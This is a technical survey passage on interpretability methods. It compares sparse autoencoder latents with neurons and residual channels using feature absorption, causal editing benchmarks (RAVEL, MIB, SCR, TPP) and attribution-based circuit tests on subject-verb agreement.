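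### Feature absorption

A latent can do well on a probing task and still miss some cases for a systematic reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. An SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has a latent that is active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active on that word instead.

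The "short" latent also carries the information that the word starts with S, an effect the researchers call feature absorption. Its decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

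The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces the activation $s + t$. Two separate latents reconstruct it perfectly with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent with the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can switch off the general "starts with S" latent for that word without making the reconstruction worse.

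Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a real language model, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Increasing *k* helps a probe little here, because each absorbing latent may cover only one word.

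Their original measure relied on ablation, which limited it to the first 17 or so layers of Gemma-2-2B. Later than that, attention has already copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect. SAEBench uses a score without ablation. It starts from an ordinary probe for the letter, with direction $p$ of length 1. A latent with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents for the letter, which sparse probing identifies, and $A$ that of the absorbing latents. If $M$ is smaller than $x \cdot p$, the amount in the model's own activation, then

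$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The final score is the average over all test words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly.

For example, suppose $x \cdot p = 10$ for "short", with the main latent contributing 2 and the "short" latent contributing 6. The word's score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$. If the main latent contributes the full 10 on 19 other S-words, those words score 0, and the average over all 20 words is $0.75/20 \approx 0.04$.

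Neurons can have similar gaps. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the largest Pythia model that is active on most verbs but not passive ones. However, a sparsity penalty can't explain this gap.

The formula works poorly for neurons. With the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, every unit outside the main set that makes a positive contribution counts as absorbing. In a full neuron basis, thousands of neurons make small positive or negative contributions. If the main neuron contributes 1, the other positive contributions add up to 30 and the negative ones to −21, the total is 10 as before, but the score is $30/31 \approx 0.97$. The score is high because the representation is spread out, not because of absorption. The near-zero scores that Ye and colleagues report for neurons probably come from a stricter variant, in which a few units have to account for most of the contribution.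 It would be more informative to compare the S-words that the best neuron misses with those that the best latent misses.

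## Changing units and measuring what else changes

Sparse probing shows that a unit's activity correlates with a concept, but not whether the model uses the unit or what else depends on it. Finding that out requires changing the unit and observing the output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ranks latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, compares these rankings with the effects of changing the latents, and concludes that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses a toy model with known features, points out that zeroing a latent can change nothing even when its decoder direction exactly matches a feature, because the encoder may not activate the latent when that feature is present.

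A good test also checks for side effects. If changing a set of units alters the country a model gives for a city but also disrupts everything else it has learned about the city, the units aren't specific to country.

### Moving a country from Tokyo to Paris

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for this purpose. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. A typical test goes as follows:

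1. Run the model on a text about Tokyo and record the unit values at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on a prompt about Paris, but give the chosen "country" units their Tokyo values.
3. Check the answers. Asked for the country of Paris, the model should now answer Japan. Asked for the language, it should still answer French.

Activation patching sets units to the values they take on another input. Huang and colleagues prefer this to setting units to arbitrary values, because most arbitrary values never occur on any real input.

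The cause score for an attribute is the share of prompts about that attribute on which the answer changes to the second city's. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

For example, suppose the edit changes the country in 80% of cases, while the language stays the same in 60% and the continent in 70%. Isolation is then 0.65 and the overall score is 0.725. An edit that does nothing has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, provided the model already knew the answers. Copying Tokyo's whole vector ideally gives a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0. Both edits get an overall score of about 0.5, so only the amount by which a score exceeds 0.5 is evidence of separation.

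Someone still has to choose the country units. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues learn the choice by training a mask. Each unit $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$, and its edited value is a blend of its values for the two cities:

$$f_i' = \big(1 - s_i\big)\, f_i^{\text{Paris}} + s_i\, f_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training, which forces each unit to one side or the other. With $m_i = 0.5$, the blend is 62% Tokyo at $T = 1$ and over 99% Tokyo at $T = 0.1$. Training adjusts only the mask and uses 7,000 examples, of which half should change the answer and half shouldn't. Another 3,000 examples are used for testing.

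For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method that isn't tied to existing units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector and swaps some coordinates of the rotated vector. Combined with a mask, it scored 0.87, which serves as a rough ceiling for SAEs, since nobody knows how far the model itself separates these attributes. Country and language are one of the hardest pairs to separate, and Huang and colleagues had difficulty with them using all five of their supervised methods. Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore a demanding test.

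The original RAVEL experiments on Llama2-7B compared latents with residual channels. The channels scored 52.2% on new entities and 49.8% on new prompt templates, against 48.6% and 46.8% for the latents. But RAVEL selected the channels with a mask trained on interventions and the latents with a linear classifier trained without them, so the gap could come from the selection method. SAEBench avoids this problem by selecting latents with a mask.

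SAEBench also found that RAVEL scores tended to be best at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200, so a dense basis isn't at an obvious disadvantage on this test. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each active latent.

### Ablating a concept: SCR and TPP

Changing a few strong units can flip an answer even if many other units also carry the concept. Zeroing units (zero ablation) is a harder test, because it removes the concept only if it covers all the units that matter. That is why Karvonen and colleagues designed Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) around it. Both tests measure the effect on linear probes that read the activations directly, without running the rest of the language model.

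SCR starts with a set of biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained to tell the professions apart on these texts learns to rely partly on gender. The test then zeroes the units that contribute most to a separate gender probe, usually 20 of them, and measures the profession probe's accuracy on a balanced set with all four combinations:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

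Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict profession from data without the bias. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is $0.15/0.30 = 0.5$, so ablation recovered half of the accuracy lost to the bias. If the gender units also carry information about professions, ablating them can lower accuracy and make the score negative. The benchmark repeats this for other pairs of professions, and for Amazon reviews, where sentiment replaces gender.

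TPP needs no biased dataset. It trains one probe per class, for instance to tell accountants from everyone else, and picks the units that contribute most to each probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the units for class $i$. Then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

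The paper prints both differences the other way round, which would make good results negative, but its text treats high scores as good. Suppose there are two probes with these accuracies:

| Probe | Before | After zeroing the accountant units | After zeroing the dentist units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Dentist | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The intended drops are 0.25 and 0.20, which average 0.225. The unintended drops are 0.02 and 0.01, which average 0.015. The TPP score is the difference, 0.21. If zeroing either set reduced both probes to guessing, at 0.50, the intended and unintended drops would both average 0.44 and the score would be 0. General damage therefore can't produce a good score, but it can hide units that do separate the classes.

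Both scores need some caution even for comparing SAEs with each other, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found them unreliable.

### Zero is a different edit for a dense unit

A latent is zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero usually changes nothing. When it is active, zeroing it moves it to a value it often has. A neuron or residual channel may rarely be near zero, so setting it to zero can be a large and unnatural change.

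The effect on a linear probe is easy to calculate. Let the probe have weights $w$, and let the unit have direction $d$ and activation $a = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta$ its deviation from that average on the current text. Zeroing the unit changes the probe's output by

$$-a\,(w \cdot d) = -\mu\,(w \cdot d) - \delta\,(w \cdot d)$$

The first term is the same for every text, so it only moves the probe's output up or down. The second term removes the information about this text that the unit provides to the probe.

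Suppose a dense unit has the value 5.5 in biographies of women and 4.5 in biographies of men, and $w \cdot d = 1$. Zeroing it lowers the output by 5.5 or 4.5, which could easily put every text in the same class. Replacing it with its average of 5 changes the output by only −0.5 or +0.5 and removes exactly the gender difference. Suppose instead that a latent is 5 on a tenth of the texts and 0 on the rest. Zeroing it changes the output on only that tenth, while replacing it with its average of 0.5 would change the output on every text.

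Zero is therefore a natural "off" value for latents, but the average is a better one for many dense units. SAEBench's PCA baseline subtracts the average from activations, and one can do the same for neurons. Using zero is probably most problematic for the residual channels with extreme values. It may be only a mild problem for neurons in a gated MLP, whose activations can be positive or negative and may average close to zero.

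The risk grows when the rest of the model runs on the edited activations. Later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Activation patching helps because every value it inserts has occurred on a real input, but combining some units' values from the Paris input with others from the Tokyo input may still produce a new vector.

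Latents have a difficulty of their own, the reconstruction error term. Write $x_P = \text{decode}(f_P) + e_P$ for Paris and $x_T = \text{decode}(f_T) + e_T$ for Tokyo. If one copies every latent from Tokyo and keeps the error from Paris, the result is

$$x' = \text{decode}(f_T) + e_P = x_T + (e_P - e_T)$$

So some information about Paris remains even after swapping every latent, and if that information includes the country, it limits the cause score. Dropping the error instead makes the model run on an imperfect reconstruction, including on prompts where the answer should stay the same. A neuron basis avoids both problems because copying all of its units gives exactly $x_T$.

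### Latents against residual channels

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made an early comparison in which every basis got a trained mask. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities that the model knew, editing the residual stream at the city's name. What they call neurons are residual channels. The scores for changing the country while preserving the continent were:

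| Basis | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual channels | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| The other three SAEs | 43 to 59 | 44 to 64 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |

The best SAE roughly matched the channels, and the others did worse. But the channels weren't good either. At layer 1, the mask moved 89% of the channels, which is not far from copying the whole vector. The country changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent stayed the same only 46% of the time. The TopK SAE's mask moved only 1.5% of the latents, but about 98% of the latents were inactive, and it moved around 70% of the active ones. Neither basis had a small, separate set of country units.

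Poor reconstruction probably explains some of the SAEs' losses, although two of the results are hard to reconcile. With one SAE's reconstruction in place at layer 1 and no edit, the model kept only 1% of its knowledge of the cities. Yet edits through the same SAE produced the right country 86% of the time. Perhaps the two measurements treated the error term differently.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), made a larger comparison using newer models and SAEs. It has one track for circuits and another for causal variables, which are intermediate quantities that the model might compute on the way to its answer. For each task, the researchers wrote a simple algorithm with such a variable. They then tested whether swapping a set of units changes the model's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output.

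In multiple-choice questions, for example, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D and the third is correct, while the second prompt labels them W to Z and the first is correct. Transferring the position from the second prompt to the original should make the model answer A, the original's first label, and transferring the answer letter should make it answer W. The score is the share of these edits that produce the expected output.

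Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. Their comparison of SAEs with neurons takes place in the residual stream, so it again concerns residual channels. They trained masks on these channels and on latents from two public SAE collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table gives the average percentages across layers, for Gemma-2-2B first and then Llama-3.1-8B:

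| Variable | Whole vector | SAE latents | Residual channels | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer position, questions about colours | 44 / 46 | 51 / 58 | 63 / 66 | 77 / 77 |
| Answer position, school science questions | 43 / 47 | 54 / 55 | 63 / 69 | 76 / 74 |
| Continent of a city | 48 / 53 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 68 | 75 / 75 |
| Country of a city | 49 / 47 | 49 / 50 | 53 / 53 | 57 / 58 |
| Language of a city | 45 / 47 | 53 / 55 | 54 / 58 | 62 / 63 |
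| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 29 / 35 | 32 / 38 | 33 / 47 | 31 / 54 |

The channels beat the latents in every row and also on the answer letter, for a total of 16 out of 16 comparisons. If we compare only each method's best layer, the latents lead in three cases, each by one percentage point. The gaps are large for multiple-choice questions and small for cities. The addition results are hard to use because Gemma's are at chance and the models may not compute a carried 1.

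Some of the latents' disadvantage may come from the setup. Every edit to latents kept the original prompt's error term, which leaves the trace described above. The colour questions provided only about 100 examples, and a mask over a large dictionary has more parameters to learn from them than a mask over 2,304 channels. The team also didn't search thoroughly for the best training settings. Still, the result held across several tasks and two model families, which is fairly strong evidence that these latents are no better than residual channels for controlling a known variable.

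DAS beat the channels in all but one cell of the table, so some directions that cut across the coordinates work better as units than single coordinates do. An SAE could in principle have found those directions. The best units may not even be directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements on causal variables in a competition on the same benchmark.

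The main evidence on neurons in the strict sense is still the RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores from Ye and colleagues, which mostly showed no clear difference between neurons and SAEs. Outside circuit research, no 2026 work seems to have edited both MLP activations and latents in the same setup. So MIB's clear result applies only to residual channels.

### Latents against supervised dictionaries

One paper's history shows that a better SAE can change the result. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared latents with the best dictionary they could build by hand for a single task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this largely with a known group of attention heads. Three attributes describe each prompt: the name to predict, the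 repeated name and their order.

In the supervised dictionary, the vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that answer, minus the overall average. Changing the answer from Mary to Alex means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Alex's. More than 80% of the time, edits of this kind led to the same prediction as inserting the real activation from a prompt with the new answer.

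The test for SAEs searches for up to *k* latents to remove from or add to an original activation to bring it as close as possible to a target activation. The chosen latents can differ for every prompt, and the test doesn't assume that any of them stands for a name. In the 2024 version, editing two to six latents in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more latents, and they did no better than task-trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values.

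The conclusion changed in the final version (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), which reports that two newer designs, Gated and TopK SAEs, are competitive with the supervised dictionary, at least when trained on the task's own data. Neither version includes neurons, and the edits are in attention heads, which have none. Follow-up work on the same test, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, notes that the first evaluations were exploratory and were not optimized for SAE performance. Poor scores in the other comparisons may therefore reflect the particular SAE used rather than SAEs in general. SAEBench also suggests this. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together, did best on RAVEL, SCR and TPP within the usual range of L0, and beat other designs on SCR by a wide margin.

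Some gaps in what SAEs learn may be harder to fix with a better design. In one attention head, ablating either the answer name or the repeated name affects the output similarly. But the SAEs learned latents for many individual answer names and few for repeated names. Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was because the answer-name vectors are slightly longer. When they shrank those vectors in the activations, new SAEs learned more latents for repeated names. So the presence of a slightly stronger concept can make an SAE miss one that the model uses. A neuron basis can't lose information in this way, though it may spread a concept over many units.

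### Choosing units with labelled examples

All of these tests use known answers to choose units. RAVEL and MIB train masks on examples with the desired outputs, SCR and TPP choose units with probes trained on class labels, and the search by Makelov and colleagues uses a known target activation. Doing better on these tests therefore shows that a basis contains a set of units that controls the concept fairly separately from other concepts. It doesn't show that a researcher without that information would find the set, or that any unit in it has a clear meaning.

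Mueller and colleagues did not penalize the number of units in a mask, so their best-scoring sets could contain a large share of the residual channels. Such large sets would be fine for controlling the model but of little use for reading the units one by one. Huang and colleagues varied the size from about 1% to 50% of the units and found that larger sets generally raise the cause score and lower isolation. Comparing bases at equal set sizes would be more informative than reporting a single best score.

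Results also depend on how the test examples are chosen. Huang and colleagues hold out whole cities or whole prompt templates, so a mask has to work on new ones. Chaudhary and Geiger randomly split pairs drawn from the same 40 cities, which makes it easier for a mask to succeed by learning facts about individual cities. Comparisons also need random controls, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that random dictionaries can match trained ones at this kind of editing.

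Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to how people would use labelled units. They first matched latents to descriptions such as "the answer is Mary", using only the prompts on which each latent was active. They then allowed edits only to the latents whose descriptions best fitted the attribute being edited. This worked almost as well as the unrestricted search with SAEs trained on the task, but with SAEs trained on general text it again took many latents to get a noticeable effect.

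## Attribution scores and circuit size

To trace how a model reached a particular output, researchers score every unit by how much it contributed and keep the highest-scoring units, which form a circuit. If small circuits of neurons reproduce a behaviour as well as small circuits of latents do, there is less reason to train an SAE.

In the best-known comparison before 2026, latents needed far smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues found no such gap when they changed both which coordinates they counted as neurons and how they computed the attribution scores.

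### Estimating what a unit contributes

Activation patching measures a unit's contribution exactly. Suppose the original input $x$ is "The parents" and the counterfactual input $x'$ is "The parent". Let $m$ be the difference between the model's logits for "are" and "is", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The effect of a unit $v$ is the amount by which $m$ falls when $v$ takes its value from $x'$:

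$$E(v) = m(x) - m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

This takes one run per unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Circuit researchers count a neuron as a separate unit at each token, so a six-token sentence would need about 2.75 million runs.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as $v$ changes:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

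The estimate needs two forward passes, to get the values on $x$ and $x'$, and one backward pass. It is exact if $m$ is linear in $v$, but can be badly wrong if the relationship is curved.

Integrated gradients (IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over $n$ points between the two values:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{i}{n}(v(x) - v(x'))}$$

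Varying a single unit over infinitely many points would give its exact effect, because integrating a derivative gives back the change in the function. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed this version for units inside a model. They used 10 points and processed in parallel the units that don't depend on each other. This takes far less compute than exact patching, but the result is no longer exact because the other units change at the same time.

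Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, like attribution patching, but takes the gradient of a simplified model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from an older method for explaining neural networks, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. RelP treats each nonlinear step as an input multiplied by some factor, and freezes the factor at its value on $x$. For instance, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, so RelP freezes the gate. In normalisation it freezes the number that the vector is divided by, and in attention it freezes how much weight each earlier token gets. The score is then

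$$E_{\text{RelP}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

A small example shows how the methods differ. Let $m = \min(h, 1)$, so the output rises with $h$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose $h$ is 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual:

- Patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1.
- The gradient at $h = 2$ is 0, so attribution patching gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. The unit is responsible for the whole output and gets no credit.
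- The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. IG therefore gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$.
- One can write $m$ as $g \cdot h$, where the gate $g$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ at $h = 2$. With the gate frozen, the gradient is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$.

The frozen gate is exact here only because the counterfactual value is 0. If $h$ were 0.5 on the counterfactual, patching and IG would both give 0.5, but the frozen gate would give $1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$. So RelP is still an approximation, though in this case a much better one than the plain gradient.

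Gated MLPs need one more rule because each neuron multiplies two functions of the same input. Suppose the input is $z = 1$ and the neuron computes $2z \times 3z = 6z^2$. Its activation is 6, but the gradient is 12, so multiplying input by gradient gives twice the activation. RelP therefore halves gradients that pass through such products. Without this half rule, the score for a path through five gated MLPs would be $2^5 = 32$ times too large. Arora and colleagues prove that, with the rule, the scores keep the same total from layer to layer when the comparison value is zero.

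Freezing also loses information. A neuron may matter because it changes which word a later attention head attends to, and its RelP score doesn't include that effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both gradient methods, attribution patching and RelP, with exact patching on 100 pairs of "Mary and John" sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other models they tried, although it helped less for attention outputs. But they summed the scores over each vector's coordinates, so this test doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual neurons.

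### Testing a circuit

An attribution score only suggests which units matter. To test a circuit $C$, researchers go back to the original model and ablate units. Let $m(M)$ be the average of $m$ for the full model, $m(C)$ its average when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its mean value, and $m(\varnothing)$ its average when all units are. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

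where $M \setminus C$ means everything except the circuit. Ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If $m$ is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 4.1 with only the circuit and 1.3 without it, faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$ and completeness is $0.8/4 = 0.2$.

Both measures are necessary because a model can have redundant components. Suppose two neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and either one is enough for the model to choose the right verb form. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other neuron is still enough when the circuit is removed.

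These tests provide a less complete explanation than the word "circuit" can suggest. All the sentences built from one template have the same structure, so the mean activations still carry the information that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply what differs between sentences, here whether the subject is singular or plural. The test also ablates only the kind of unit under study, so when the units are MLP neurons, all the attention heads keep working normally.

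### The agreement benchmark

Marks and colleagues tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence structures:

| Structure | Example | Correct verb | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

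Each sentence has a counterfactual in which the relevant noun has the other number, such as "The secretary near the cars".

Sparse Feature Circuits (Marks et al., 2024) compares neurons with SAE latents in Pythia-70M, using SAEs trained on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Fewer than 100 SAE latents reproduced most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to reproduce half of it. Ablating only a few of the latents destroyed the performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect. These measurements start at layer 2 because units in earlier layers mostly respond to specific words, which may not appear in the test sentences.

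In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. Their neuron circuits use these coordinates instead of SAE latents. The 1,500 "neurons" were therefore coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, none of which are neurons in the strict sense.

The SAE circuits also benefited from error nodes, each of which treats the whole reconstruction error for one site and token as a single unit. An error node can carry a lot of information, and Marks and colleagues say that comparing it with one neuron isn't fair, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance, while removing them from attention and the MLPs did less harm.

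There was already some evidence that neurons can represent grammatical number. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an MLP neuron in Gemma 2B that is active only when the subject is plural. Its activation is then negative, and it promotes plural verb forms in several languages.

### The new comparison with MLP activations

Arora and colleagues ran the four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and included MLP activations. For each task, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences, built circuits from the $k$ highest-scoring units, and tested these circuits on 40 other pairs. They repeated this for many values of $k$ to see how faithfulness and completeness change with circuit size.

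The latents came from Llama Scope SAEs with 32,768 latents per site and layer, eight times the number of coordinates in each vector. As in the original benchmark, a circuit could include an error node if the node's score was high enough.

With IG, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates that performed equally well. This removed most of the gap between neurons and latents, but the latents' circuits were still somewhat smaller. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the rest of the gap. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those on the residual stream.

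The first result makes sense given how an MLP writes its output. A neuron with activation $a$ and output direction $d$ adds $a\,d$ to the residual stream. If $w$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the MLP's output, the neuron contributes approximately

$$a\,(w \cdot d) = a \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j d_j$$

One neuron thus affects all 4,096 output coordinates. If every term in the sum were equal, keeping 90% of this neuron's effect would take 3,687 coordinates. Real terms are unequal and partly cancel, so the number may be smaller, but there's no particular reason for the effect to concentrate in a few coordinates. A latent doesn't have this problem, because its decoder direction can also extend over all the coordinates.

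The scores fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues found that neurons' scores were more spread out than those of the other coordinates, with more extreme values, so the top few neurons account for more of the total. The highest-scoring neurons also came from many layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

Improving the attribution method without changing the site was not enough to close the gap between latents and "neurons". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already tried RelP in the original setup, with Pythia-70M and the SAEs from Marks and colleagues. About 100 latents still accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 "neurons" accounted for only half.

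| Units compared with latents | With IG | With RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates of outputs and the residual stream | far larger circuits (Marks and colleagues) | still far larger circuits (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) |
| Neurons | somewhat larger circuits (Arora and colleagues) | about equal circuits (Arora and colleagues) |

The rows come from different models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But Arora and colleagues also found the 100-fold difference within a single model, using the same attribution method for both kinds of unit. Choosing the right site seems to matter most, and RelP provides the final improvement. The earlier result was right about the coordinates that Marks and colleagues tested, but it wasn't evidence against neurons in the strict sense.

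### Other models, unpaired data and connections

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The circuits needed were again about 100 times smaller with neurons than with MLP output coordinates. The paper describes neurons as "competitive" with latents but elsewhere says that they "approach" the SAEs' performance, which suggests that latents may still have had a small lead. For Gemma-2-2B, increasing the SAE's width from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference.

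For many behaviours, there are no neat pairs of sentences to compare, so Arora and colleagues also computed scores without counterfactuals, using zero as the comparison value. The RelP score is then the unit's activation times its gradient. In this setting, neurons gave the smallest circuits of all the units tested, and RelP again found smaller circuits than IG did. However, $m$ was still the difference between the right verb and its other form, so someone had to specify the wrong answer.

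A full account of a circuit also includes the connections between units. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each example, which gives about 500,000 possible connections, and kept only the strongest connections. RelP worked best when they blocked gradients through the MLPs in between, so that a connection's score counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another. About 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of over 80%, but that is far too many for a person to read. They report this number as 10% of the candidates, although 100,000 is 20% of 500,000. The experiment didn't include latents, so it's unclear whether a circuit of latents would need fewer connections.

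Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the circuit track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. This track looks for connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the score is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, against 0.74 for random choices. The best earlier method also averaged 0.08, and it was a plain gradient times the change in activation. A version of IG averaged 0.10. RelP did better than the plain gradient on the harder set of school science questions (0.15 against 0.18) but worse on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11). So RelP's large advantage in GPT-2 Large doesn't carry over to every setting. Since the units here are whole components, the track also can't show whether neurons or latents make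 better circuits.

### How much the result proves

Neurons matched latents in the agreement test even though two details of the test favoured latents. Each layer had 32,768 SAE latents to choose from but only 14,336 neurons. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes, each of which counts as one unit but may contain information from all 4,096 coordinates.

However, a circuit with 200 neurons could require up to 400 labels, one for each sign of each neuron. The result also depends on the choice of SAEs. Arora and colleagues tested one public collection on Llama, and better SAEs might have produced smaller circuits.

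The more serious limitation is the choice of tasks. All four concern grammatical number, a binary property, and the test sentences come from the same templates as the training sentences. A model may well have dedicated neurons for something so common and simple. Arora and colleagues also traced other behaviours, including how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they used only neurons, so we can't tell from these cases whether latents would have needed fewer units.

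Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller neuron circuit for agreement in a different model, Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number at the subject, the head moves this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there.

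They didn't measure faithfulness and completeness, but two related quantities. Let $G$ be the average difference in log probability between the original verb and the counterfactual one. It was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on the counterfactual ones. Fixing the circuit at its mean values reduced $G$ to 0.76, and giving it the values from the counterfactual sentence changed $G$ to −2.29. This gives

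$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

Necessity resembles completeness, except that high values are good. Sufficiency is easier to achieve than faithfulness, because everything outside the circuit keeps its normal activations. This is probably one reason Yao and colleagues needed only 18 neurons when Arora and colleagues needed about 200. Yao and colleagues also left out the first layer's MLP, because ablating it at the subject damaged the model in general. They accepted that some information travels by other routes.

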